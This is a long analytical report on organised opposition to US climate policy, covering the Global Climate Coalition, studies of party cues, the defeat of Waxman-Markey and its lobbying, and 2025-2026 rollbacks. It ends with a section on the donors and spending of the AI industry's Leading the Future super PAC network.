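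Even so, near-equal attention in serious newspapers is much more than the contrarians' scientific standing would justify. Journalists' habit of giving both sides a hearing helps explain it. But the average citizen may not have heard much from the think tanks. *Think Tanks That Deny Climate Science Get More Coverage Now*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, found that five such think tanks together featured on national television news 62 times from 2014 to 2018. That is about once a month across all the networks it checked, which a regular viewer could easily have missed.

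### The argument from cost

The studies above mostly treat the counter-movement as a source of scientific doubt. But the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group founded in 1989, put at least as much effort into arguing that emissions cuts would be expensive. Brulle's *Advocating inaction* (2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax filings, archives, interviews, press reports and 18 appearances before Congress.

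The coalition released its first commissioned study in July 1989, a month after its founding. The study calculated that cutting carbon emissions by 20 percent by 2000 would raise the cost of power by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments, which it repeated for as long as it existed: that the science was uncertain, that action would damage the economy, and that developing countries must also take part. Nexus Media News quotes Brulle's summary of the approach, which was to attack the science when possible but "always, always play up the economics".

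The economic studies counted the cost of cutting emissions but largely left out the cost of not cutting them. Paul Bernstein, an economist who wrote several of them, later acknowledged that the omission was intentional and that the studies were therefore incomplete. In 1998 a study for the coalition put the direct cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, at $2,700 for a family of four. An article drawing on a coalition-sponsored study gave a national cost of up to $120 billion, while the White House estimated $7 billion to $12 billion.

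The coalition's attack on the science was less successful. In December 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. That month, according to Brulle, the coalition's own scientists told it in an internal memo that virtually all of the contrarians' scientific arguments were false. The coalition still joined a public campaign that accused Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the IPCC's conclusion, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chair defended Santer, governments endorsed the report, and one IPCC official later called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition in October 1996.

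In September 1997 the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the planned Kyoto treaty. Its theme was "It's not global and it won't work", and its main argument was that the treaty would raise petrol prices and hurt the economy. William O'Keefe, the coalition's chief executive, considered the campaign very successful in turning public opinion against Kyoto. His opinion is some evidence of its effect, but he was not a neutral judge of his own campaign.

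So the coalition's largest public campaign was mainly about economic costs. Someone who saw the advertisements and came to oppose Kyoto because of petrol prices could still have accepted everything in the IPCC report. Polls on belief in climate science would not detect this persuasion, and therefore a study can find no effect on scientific belief and still miss an effect on support for climate policy.

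The coalition also saw public opinion as a way to influence senators. A 1995 plan focused on particular congressional districts and on recruiting local business leaders to speak there. When the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, most members weren't interested because they thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway. In July 1997, the Senate had voted 95–0 for a measure by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel that opposed any treaty without emissions cuts by developing countries.

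Brulle concludes that the coalition's lobbying contributed to that vote, which seems right, but the measure would probably have passed with less lobbying too, since no senator voted against it. Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action* puts the coalition's budget at between $500,000 and $2 million a year, and quotes Brulle on its "enormous success". Much of the evidence for this success comes from people who worked for the coalition and from its own reports to its parent body, the National Association of Manufacturers. In 2001 the White House prepared talking points telling the coalition that President Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of its input, but politicians say such things to visitors out of politeness, and Bush may have had other reasons.

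Other opponents later shifted the same way. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* reports that contrarian writing between 2000 and 2020 moved gradually from attacks on the science to attacks on proposed solutions.

Trade associations have since spent far larger sums on publicity. In *Big Oil's trade group allies outspent clean energy groups*, Downie and Brulle (2023) examined the tax filings of 89 associations active on climate issues between 2008 and 2018. The associations spent $2.2 billion on advertising and promotion, three times the $729 million they spent on lobbying. They also gave $394 million in grants to groups such as think tanks, universities and associations of mayors.

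Downie and Brulle say that not all of the $2.2 billion the 89 associations spent on advertising was directly about climate policy. An advertisement that presents an oil company as clean and patriotic, for example, may not mention a bill. Some of the money also came from associations without a history of opposing climate policy, since those with such a history spent only $2 billion on political activities of every kind. The opponents still outspent the associations that supported climate policy, such as those for wind and solar power, by 27 to 1.

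Downie and Brulle think this spending probably helps explain why Congress took almost 35 years after James Hansen's testimony to pass a major climate law. They may well be right, but their figures show only how much the associations spent, not what people thought after seeing the advertisements.

### From the news to the public

Contrarian messages can change minds in an experiment. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* reviews studies in which a few misleading statistics lowered people's acceptance that climate change is real. In one, researchers told people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and also gave them material casting doubt on that agreement. Their estimates of the agreement ended up about where they had started. In another experiment, misinformation undid the effect of the facts when people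 saw it after them, but not when they saw it first.

Everyone in an experiment sees the message, but most people may never come across a Heartland Institute report in ordinary life. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula have argued that this weakens the usual claim that the money created public doubt, and that Republican voters were mostly reacting to Democrats.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a single measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They also used a computer to track possible causes of scepticism in news coverage, including messages from each party's politicians. Changes in signals from party leaders were followed by changes in opinion, and signals from Democrats had the clearest relationship with scepticism, including among Republicans.

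One proposed explanation is out-group cue-taking. Most people don't have time to study climate models, so they take cues from politicians, both those they trust and those they dislike. A Republican who hears Al Gore call for urgent action may conclude that climate change is a Democratic cause and become more sceptical, without having read a contrarian report.

The news coverage gives this some support. After *An Inconvenient Truth*, Gore's 2006 documentary, climate was in the news more than ever, but contrarian organisations were not especially prominent in the coverage. Journalists mostly reported what Democrats were saying. Republican politicians said less, and much of it was ambiguous until the Tea Party, a populist movement within the party, emerged in 2009. A Republican voter following the news in 2007 would have learned the Democrats' position clearly but had to guess at their own party's.

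Polls alone can't show that party signals caused the scepticism, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Experiments of this type randomly vary what people are told about the parties' positions, then compare their opinions. Merkley and Stecula take the results as further evidence that party signals affect climate scepticism. People on Mechanical Turk are not a representative sample of Americans, and a survey can't reproduce years of watching the news, but random assignment makes it possible to test for a causal effect, which the polls alone could not do.

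*Debate*, the Breakthrough Institute's introduction to an exchange in the Breakthrough Journal, quotes an essay written for the journal that found "relatively little evidence that this misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public". According to the essay's calculations, deniers appeared in no more than 25 percent of news articles on climate change between 1984 and 2014.

George Marshall, who founded the communications charity Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*. He thinks 25 percent is a great deal of attention for people with so little scientific support. He also objects to counting messages as if each had the same force. A scientist who lists every uncertainty will usually be less persuasive than a confident performer with a good story, so one contrarian in a news report may sway the audience more than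 three scientists.

Both objections are fair, though the second needs evidence that Marshall doesn't supply. His most useful point comes from a professional denier, who told him that while environmentalists were shut in their offices writing reports, "we were all across conservative talk radio". Talk radio is hard to collect and code, and a study of mainstream news would largely miss it. It also reached the people whose opinions changed most. Averages over many outlets can hide differences between them. *US television news coverage of climate change policy* (Landgren, Osborne-Gowey and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes coverage that was balanced in aggregate but polarised.

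The poll analysis also relies on at most 56 data points, one for each quarter from 2001 to 2014. Between 2006 and 2010, Gore's film, a deep recession, a serious attempt at a climate bill and the rise of the Tea Party could all have affected American public opinion. With so few points, any estimate of their separate effects will depend heavily on which variables the model includes.

Marshall agrees with Merkley and Stecula that environmentalists presented climate change in a way that appealed mainly to their own supporters, and concedes that the deniers he has met were driven more by "narcissism and missionary zeal" than by Exxon's money. However, he doubts that influence runs only from politicians and journalists to the public, since they also respond to their voters and readers.

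An earlier study by researchers on the other side of this argument had already found that politicians had a large effect. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. Accounting for the economy, it compared this measure with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, signals from political leaders, and campaigning by advocacy groups on both sides. Political signals and economic conditions had the largest effects. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed those two. Scientific information had little effect, and extreme weather had none.

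Brulle and his co-authors differ from Merkley and Stecula on the effect Democrats had. In the 2012 study, statements by Democrats in Congress raised public concern, while Republican votes against environmental measures lowered it. That study therefore suggests that Republicans' own behaviour did the most to lower concern, whereas Merkley and Stecula emphasise the backlash against Democrats. The results don't quite contradict each other, because concern and scepticism are different measures, and a speech by a leading Democrat could worry Democratic voters, irritate Republican ones and still raise average concern nationally. But anyone who cites Merkley and Stecula as proof that Democrats should have kept quiet ought to cite the 2012 study as well.

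### Where the two accounts meet

Politicians are central to both accounts, and other research supports this. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. This suggests that they learned climate scepticism from political debate, since a general distrust of scientists should have produced the same pattern on both subjects. Tesler also finds, in experiments and in comparisons over time and between countries, that climate scepticism varies with what political leaders say. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), a review of this literature, likewise finds that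 political leaders often cause attitudes to harden.

This fits poorly with the simplest account, in which fossil-fuel money paid for reports that persuaded the public. The money could still have had an indirect effect. Contrarian think tanks and industry coalitions could have supplied arguments to Republican politicians and conservative broadcasters, and voters could then have followed those politicians and broadcasters. Backlash against Democrats could have worked alongside this, since Republicans who wanted to disagree with Gore still needed arguments, and the think tanks had many available.

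Stecula later accepted something close to this. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation*, a chapter he co-led with the misinformation researcher John Cook, treats organised campaigns and people's own motives as working together. On that view, the campaigns persuaded some conservatives that the science was unsettled, but probably would not have persuaded people who did not want to believe that. The chapter also reports that left and right differ most in their belief in climate change in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States and Australia. This fits with industry influence, though workers and towns that depend on coal and oil have their own reasons to dislike the science's conclusions.

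The step from the organisations to the politicians is the least studied part of the longer route. Farrell's finding that the language of Congress grew no closer to contrarian texts is slight evidence against this step, but his measure is crude and would miss a senator who took the organisations' advice and used different words. The few Republican leaders who have taken a favourable position on climate seem to have persuaded some of their voters. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had advocated a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010. If the counter-movement's money helped to make that position so politically risky for Republicans, it may have affected public opinion a great deal without persuading many voters directly. None of these studies measures whether it did.

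## How far did opposition blunt the climate expertise that foundations had built?

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, usually called Waxman-Markey, came closest to turning the foundations' plan into law. It would have capped most American greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed it in June 2009, and the Senate dropped it thirteen months later without a vote. Organised opposition contributed to that defeat, probably alongside other causes. Most of the researchers, groups and state policies that foundations had paid for outlived the bill, but their federal achievements were badly weakened in 2025 and 2026.

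### A cap with business at the table

The cap would have started in 2012, tightened every year and eventually covered 85 percent of the sectors that emit greenhouse gases. It would have required covered emissions to fall below 2005 levels by 17 percent by 2020, 42 percent by 2030 and 83 percent by 2050 (Meng 2016, *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost*). Companies would have needed tradable permits for their emissions. Those that could cut emissions cheaply would have sold spare permits to those that could not, so in theory the country would have met the cap at the lowest total cost.

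Under the bill, many companies would have received free permits at first. A manufacturer would have qualified if its sector spent more than 5 percent of the value of its shipments on energy and was heavily exposed to foreign trade. The number of free permits would have fallen from 2026 and reached zero in 2035. Rules like this one took a lot of technical work, and they show how much the bill's backers would give industry in return for its support.

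Supporters of capping carbon emissions and letting companies trade permits had reason to think it would work. In 1990 Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a large environmental group, had worked with the first Bush administration on a similar market for the pollution that causes acid rain. Skocpol (2013) recounts in *Naming the Problem* that emissions fell further than expected and at lower cost. The Senate rejected carbon caps by 55 votes to 43 in 2003 and by 60 to 38 in 2005. In 2008 a third bill won 48 votes to end debate, twelve fewer than it needed, but both candidates for president that year had endorsed the idea.

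The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) went public in January 2007 to work out the next bill in advance. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members. Five were prominent environmental groups, including EDF and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), and its corporate members included electric utilities, oil refiners and carmakers. Members paid $100,000 a year and committed their chief executives to the negotiations. Foundation grants had helped EDF and NRDC prepare for this work. The partnership published its blueprint on 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama became president.

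According to *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), the companies joined because they believed a law was coming and wanted to help shape it. They also hoped to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating emissions on its own authority. The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned the report, for which the two journalists interviewed more than 75 people.

Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, argues that this gave companies the advantage in bargaining. A company could negotiate inside USCAP while its trade associations fought the result outside. EDF had staked its reputation on deals with business and couldn't easily leave, so the environmental groups kept making concessions, including free permits. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, cites Jacob Grumbach, who found the same hedging. Some companies belonged both to USCAP and to the American Coalition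 for Clean Coal Electricity, which opposed climate legislation, and USCAP's corporate members stopped lobbying for a climate law once they no longer faced the threat of one.

Even so, the insider strategy got the bill through the House on 26 June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. It would have failed without the votes of eight Republicans, because 44 Democrats voted against it. Neither chamber had passed a carbon cap before.

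### Why the Senate never voted

The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote indefinitely. Some Democrats from coal and oil states were certain to oppose it, so it needed Republican votes. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, joined the effort in November 2009 and left it in April 2010. Between those dates, the United Nations summit in Copenhagen failed to produce a binding treaty, and Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts that left the Democrats with 59 seats. The Senate formally dropped the effort on 22 July 2010.

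In Skocpol's explanation, wealthy donors and the advocacy groups they funded, such as the Koch brothers' Americans for Prosperity, wanted to push the Republican Party to the right and stop its politicians from compromising. In 2009 they gained allies across the country in Tea Party activists, who disliked environmental regulation as much as the donors did. During the August recess, protesters confronted Democratic members of Congress at public meetings while advertisements targeted senators. John McCain had co-sponsored carbon caps, and environmentalists had courted him for years, but he backed away, and no Republican senator supported the bill.

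On this account, opponents needed influence within only one party, not the support of the average voter, because a Senate rule let 41 members stop a bill. USCAP had assumed that business leaders could deliver Republican votes. That was a reasonable lesson to draw from 1990, but it proved wrong in 2009.

The supporters' public campaign also had problems. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had about $80 million to $100 million a year in funding, and a second campaign, Clean Energy Works, spent about $50 million on advertising while the Senate deliberated. Skocpol complains that the advertisements spoke of green jobs and energy independence in general terms and hardly explained what the bill would do for a family. In one May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and said it would cost each family up to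 $3,100 a year.

Economic analysis did little to help the public judge the bill. On 22 June 2009, four days before the House vote, the Heritage Foundation estimated that the bill would reduce economic output by an average of $393 billion a year. The same day, the Center for American Progress, which backed the bill, cited an estimated cost of $22 billion for 2020. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but few voters or members of Congress could have judged which was more accurate.

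Meng, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, later estimated from share prices that cutting the last tonne under the cap would have cost $5 to $19, close to the forecasts of models with academic or government funding. To reach the much higher costs in privately funded models, Meng had to assume that the emissions of companies with free permits would fall by 19 to 35 percent every year. Investors can be wrong too, and nobody can check their forecast because the bill never took effect. Still, the estimate is decent evidence that the bill failed despite fairly good economics.

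Skocpol contrasts the climate campaign with health reform, which passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, raised $47 million over two years, including $27 million from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies. The coalition built networks in dozens of states that kept pressing Democrats when the health bill was in trouble. The climate campaign spent more but had no comparable networks.

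This comparison is useful, but it probably supports less than Skocpol wants. All 60 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus had already voted for health reform on Christmas Eve 2009, and the last stage needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Local pressure could keep those Democrats from switching their votes. The climate bill needed Republican votes, and a union network would have had little influence on a Republican who feared a primary challenge from the right, though it might have persuaded a few coal-state Democrats. Skocpol concedes that the bill's defeat was in one respect unsurprising, given the 60-vote rule and the regional split among Democrats.

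Several environmentalists objected to the report. Joe Romm, the Center for American Progress blogger who had also attacked Nisbet's spending figures, insisted that the bill had 51 votes, enough for Obama to force it through by reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. Eric Pooley, an EDF vice-president, said that a loss sometimes reflects poor execution rather than a bad plan.

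Skocpol answered both Romm and Pooley in Grist. In April 2009 more than two dozen Democrats had voted for a Republican measure that ruled out the 51-vote route for climate legislation. Romm's plan would have required many of them to reverse themselves within months, which seems a decisive objection. Skocpol replied to Pooley that the environmentalists' own plan was bad and that calling 2009 a near miss would lead them to repeat it. The evidence for this is more mixed. Bartosiewicz and Miley found that the groups had failed to expect the backlash after the House vote and had started their Senate campaign too late, which are both errors of execution. But relying on companies to bring in Republicans was an error of planning.

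The foundations' plan was narrow, and they had paid for very little grassroots organising. In a 2018 paper, Nisbet mostly leaves it to other analysts to say that this lost the bill. Gunther (2018), in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, quotes a blunter Nisbet, who said the big environmental groups' theory of social change was "far too much inside the Beltway", meaning too focused on official Washington.

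However, foundations didn't fully control those groups. Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* reports that foundation grants supplied 16 percent of NRDC's revenue in the 2017 financial year, while members, other individuals and bequests supplied nearly 75 percent. Those figures are from eight years after 2009, and nearly all of the foundation money came with restrictions on its use, so it could shape particular projects more than its share of revenue suggests. Delfin and Tang's older study of grants, which Nisbet cites, found that the same funders had also supported local activists and a variety of strategies.

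Many people in Washington blamed the climate bill's failure on the recession or Obama instead. Skocpol replies that health reform passed in the same recession and that its supporters made identical complaints about Obama's leadership. The White House helped find the last votes for Waxman-Markey in the House, but when environmentalists asked for more help in the Senate, the president's chief of staff told them to get him some Republicans. Skocpol's reply about the recession is weaker than her reply about Obama. Health reform offered families insurance, while a carbon cap would raise their energy bills, so unemployment could easily have hurt the climate bill more.

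### Counting the lobbying

Lobbying leaves better records than most forms of opposition. Brulle searched 1.9 million federal lobbying records for terms such as "greenhouse", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 relevant reports. If a tenth of a sector's reports in a year mentioned such terms, Brulle counted a tenth of its spending as climate lobbying. The total for 2000 to 2016 was more than $2 billion, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying.

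| Congress | Climate hearings | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying (2016 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | 18 | 64 | $58 million |
| 2003–2004 | 7 | 80 | $58 million |
| 2005–2006 | 20 | 100 | $93 million |
| 2007–2008 | 157 | 124 | $443 million |
| 2009–2010 | 107 | 248 | $716 million |
| 2011–2012 | 41 | 114 | $315 million |
| 2013–2014 | 53 | 234 | $229 million |
| 2015–2016 | 51 | 92 | $154 million |

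Companies spent more on climate lobbying when a law looked possible. Spending peaked in 2009, at $362 million. In 2013 and 2014, members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills as in 2009 and 2010, but few had any chance of passing under divided government, and lobbying spending was less than a third as high.

Electric utilities spent the most over the whole period, $554 million, followed by fossil-fuel companies with $370 million. Together with transport companies and general business associations, they outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1. This is not a ratio of opponents to supporters, because utilities that burned a lot of natural gas tended to lobby for the 2009 bill, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. In *Fossil Fuel Industries*, Drexel University's press release about the study, Brulle says the companies work hardest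 "to upend legislative efforts" when the threat is greatest, but the study does not sort the money by side.

It also does not measure what the money achieved, and Brulle notes that the House passed the bill despite the imbalance. He cites a study of 98 policy issues by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, which found that the side with more resources did not consistently win, but that the side defending existing policy had a large advantage.

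### Did lobbying change the bill's chances?

Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, tried to quantify lobbying's effect on climate policy. They first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose, since lobbying reports don't include a company's position and its public statements may be misleading. To do this, they used a prediction market where people bet on whether the United States would adopt cap and trade by the end of 2010. If a contract that pays $1 for "yes" trades at 40 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 40 percent.

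Writing θ for that chance, a company's value on the stock market should be:

value = θ × (value with the cap) + (1 − θ) × (value without it)

If the contract rises by 10 cents and a company's shares fall 0.2 percent more than the general market can explain, investors seem to think that a cap certain to be adopted would cost the company 2 percent of its value. Meng and Rode repeated this calculation over many trading days to get an estimate for each company, then compared the estimate with the company's lobbying spending.

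McMahon, a journalist who covered the study, lists the expected losers that spent the most, led by FedEx with $35.8 million and Boeing with $27.7 million. The list also includes Duke Energy, whose chief executive was a leading member of USCAP, with $9.6 million. This fits Skocpol's view that some companies were bargaining over a bill they would rather not have had. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists General Electric and the Californian utility PG&E among the big spenders on the other side.

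Meng and Rode could not observe how much each dollar of lobbying changed the bill's chances, because they had only one bill and one result. They inferred it from the pattern of spending, using a game-theoretic model in which each company lobbies for its own benefit while taking account of the others. The model implies that expected losers lobbied more effectively than expected winners. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC), puts the bill's chance of becoming law at 55 percent without lobbying and 42 percent with it. It adds that the expected winners outspent the expected losers, though Gabbatiss calls the two sides' spending comparable, so the gap may have been small.

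The study estimates the expected cost of that 13-point drop at $60 billion. Dividing by 0.13 implies the bill was worth about $460 billion, close to the $467 billion that Gabbatiss reports. Each percentage point is worth about $4.7 billion, so if lobbying had lowered the chance by only 5 points, the cost would be about $23 billion.

The $467 billion is the worldwide climate damage that the bill's emissions cuts would have avoided, without subtracting the cost of those cuts. An early version of this research, Meng's *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion. That differs from the cost to society, but it suggests that the missing cost is not trivial. The $467 billion also depends on later Congresses leaving the cap alone for decades. Even without the bill, cheap gas, renewable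 power and a pandemic brought American emissions in 2020 more than 17 percent below their 2005 level, so most of the bill's effect would have had to come later.

The estimated 13-point effect means that in a hundred repeats of 2009, the bill would fail 58 times with lobbying and 45 times without it. Lobbying would therefore account for a net 13 of the 58 failures, or about 22 percent. Even if the estimate is right, the bill would most likely have failed without lobbying.

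There are reasons to treat the estimate with caution. The study seems to have used the same prediction market as Meng's 2016 paper, in which only 143 people traded contracts worth $190,000 in total. The contract didn't name Waxman-Markey, although the only caps Congress was seriously considering were that bill and the Senate's versions of it. The contract's price averaged 24 cents over the period, well below the 42 percent in the final result. That average includes the months when the bill was failing, but the gap also suggests that the result depends a good deal on the model. In the market's defence, investors were evidently paying attention to the bill. Shares of manufacturers that would get free permits rose relative to those of similar companies until the House vote, and the difference then shrank as the bill's prospects worsened.

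The lobbying figures may be a bigger problem. Meng says in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent over $700 million on the bill, but lobbying reports usually give one total for all the subjects they list. FedEx and United Parcel Service, both among the biggest-spending losers, were fighting each other in those years over a proposal to make it easier for FedEx's drivers to unionise. If the data count some of the spending on that fight as climate lobbying, the estimate of how effective the losers were could be very inaccurate.

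The method also needs a share price, so it cannot classify privately owned companies such as Koch Industries, or trade associations and think tanks. It leaves out advertising and the Tea Party too. The study therefore supports the view that corporate lobbying did some harm to the bill, but it does not measure how much harm the whole counter-movement did. The losers' greater effectiveness is believable mainly because Baumgartner's research also found that defending existing policy is easier than changing it.

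Meng and Rode suggest giving free permits to the companies most likely to fight a bill, which they calculate would raise its chances of passing. USCAP had already given away many permits and still won no Republican support in the Senate. If Skocpol is right that Republican senators feared their own party's activists, better deals for companies would have helped only a little.

### What the foundations did next

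Large foundations kept funding climate work after the defeat. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* reports that ClimateWorks took in $1.3 billion from them in the years after 2008 and the Energy Foundation $940 million, though the two groups spent much of it abroad.

But the foundations gave up on their preferred policy, at least for a time. In Nisbet's database of grants from 19 foundations between 2011 and 2015, only about $740,000 out of $557 million went specifically to promoting a carbon tax or cap and trade. The foundations gave $42 million to oppose coal, much of it for the Sierra Club's campaign to close coal-fired power stations, and $140 million to renewable energy and efficiency. They also spent $23 million on mobilising the public about climate change. Most of this went to large national organisations, including $10 million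 for the Nature Conservancy, so it only partly addressed the complaint that foundations neglected the grassroots.

Many of the same experts now worked on regulation. The foundations gave $5.4 million to promote and defend the Clean Power Plan, the EPA limits on power station emissions that Obama pursued in place of a law. Meng argues that the first Trump administration could dismantle these limits more easily because no legislation backed them.

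Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It relied on subsidies for clean energy, with no general price on carbon, and Democrats passed it by reconciliation with no Republican votes. The expertise was useful here as well. Hal Harvey, the first head of ClimateWorks, had since founded Energy Innovation, one of several research groups that gave Congress modeled estimates of how far the law would cut emissions.

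### Washington in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration targeted both the law and the science. In July 2025 Congress ended the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for electric cars and set early deadlines for its wind and solar credits. Part of the law survived, including credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture. That March, twenty-one House Republicans had signed a letter asking colleagues to protect the energy credits, many of which benefited companies in their districts, but nearly all of them voted for the cuts. This is more evidence that winning over business is not enough to hold Republican votes.

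That same month the Energy Department published a report by five researchers known for disputing mainstream views of climate risk. In it they argued that warming would do less economic damage than commonly believed. One of the five, Steven Koonin, was a fellow at the Hoover Institution, and another, Roy Spencer, had written for the Heritage Foundation. Both institutions are among the three largest recipients of foundation grants in Brulle's 2021 study. More than 85 scientists published a long rebuttal. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it convened the group.

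The EPA had cited the report when it proposed to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The agency's power to limit emissions from cars depends on that finding. When it completed the repeal in February 2026, it no longer relied on the contrarian science and instead argued that Congress had never given it this power. States and environmental groups sued. This suggests that the foundations' scientific work held up better than their legal work, which had depended on an old air-pollution law ever since the Senate failed to pass a new one.

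Federal climate science lost people as well. In April 2025 the government dismissed the nearly 400 people writing the next National Climate Assessment, and that summer the EPA announced it would close its research office. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs much of the country's climate research, lost well over a thousand staff to dismissals and early departures. However, Congress rejected a White House proposal to abolish the agency's research arm.

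Heritage's Project 2025, a plan for the next Republican president, had recommended breaking up that agency and revisiting the endangerment finding. The counter-movement had therefore prepared for power much as the foundations had prepared for 2009. But Donald Trump had called climate change a hoax for years and might have done much of this without a plan.

### States and the power industry

The most durable results are outside Washington. According to Nisbet, the Energy Foundation takes credit for renewable energy mandates in dozens of states and for helping to start the wind industry in the Midwest and solar on the West Coast. Foundations tend to overrate their own grants, and federal tax credits and cheaper equipment would have produced some of this growth anyway. Still, the mandates gave developers customers when wind and solar power were expensive, and in 2024 the two together generated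 more American electricity than coal for the first time.

Cap and trade also survived in the states. Washington's voters rejected a repeal of their programme in 2024, and California extended its own to 2045 the following year. Democrats dominate both states, and environmental groups there are strong. Pennsylvania, a large gas producer with a divided legislature, withdrew from the north-eastern states' carbon market in November 2025, before its power stations had bought any permits.

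## Who is spending against AI regulation, and what do they want?

States have also gone further than Washington in regulating artificial intelligence. The industry's largest political network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and works to elect candidates who favour a single national standard over differing state laws. By November 2026 its super PACs had disclosed about $76 million in donations, nearly all of it from four people. The network has announced much larger totals, which probably include promised money that never arrived and gifts from donors who do not have to be disclosed. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has separate super PACs for state elections.

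### How the network works

Leading the Future has one leader from each party, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt. According to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Vlasto used to work for Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, and Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future.

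The amounts below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of election filings, as of late November 2026.

| Part | What it does | Donations from outside the network | Spending for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, the main super PAC | Collects large donations and passes them on | $75.1 million | None directly |
| Think Big, a super PAC | Supports or opposes Democrats | $0.5 million | $18.5 million |
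| American Mission, a super PAC | Supports Republicans | $0.25 million | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future, a super PAC | Supports candidates who favour data centres; began advertising in mid-October 2026 | None | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Runs advertising and organising campaigns about AI policy | Not public | Not public |

The main super PAC gave its affiliates Think Big and American Mission $5 million each in 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports another $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026, along with $3 million for a state committee in Florida. The two affiliates received another $10 million each in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

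Splitting the work by party lets a candidate in a Democratic primary get help from a group that backs only Democrats, even though the same donors are also paying to elect Republicans. The network spent $18.8 million, half of its election spending, supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. It spent the remaining $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. It spent nothing opposing Republicans.

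Build American AI works on public opinion. As NOTUS explains, a non-profit can run advertisements that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI without reporting them as campaign spending, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". (Stricter rules apply to some broadcasts close to an election.)

In May 2026 Wired revealed that Build American AI was paying social media influencers. Wikipedia's *Leading the Future* puts the fee at $5,000 a video and describes scripts that presented Chinese AI as a national security threat. Many viewers would not recognise these videos as political advertising, and no report to the FEC would show what they cost.

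### Who gave the money

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the main super PAC $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. These six payments total $75 million. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

Two smaller donations went directly to the affiliates. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor, gave Think Big $500,000. A company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000.

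This record is far clearer than the one Brulle had for the climate groups, but it is still easy to count the same money twice. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group filed with the FEC over how the network reports its payments, lists $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. With the other donors, the list totals $125.1 million. The main super PAC had raised only about $75 million at the time, so the two entries must be the same $50 million, probably because election filings can record a partnership's gift once under the firm and again under the partners.

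The mistake is especially confusing because $125 million is also the total the network had announced for 2025, so the list looks like confirmation of that figure. Public Citizen treats the $50 million as the firm's money and counts it as corporate spending, which is reasonable as long as nobody also adds the founders' gifts.

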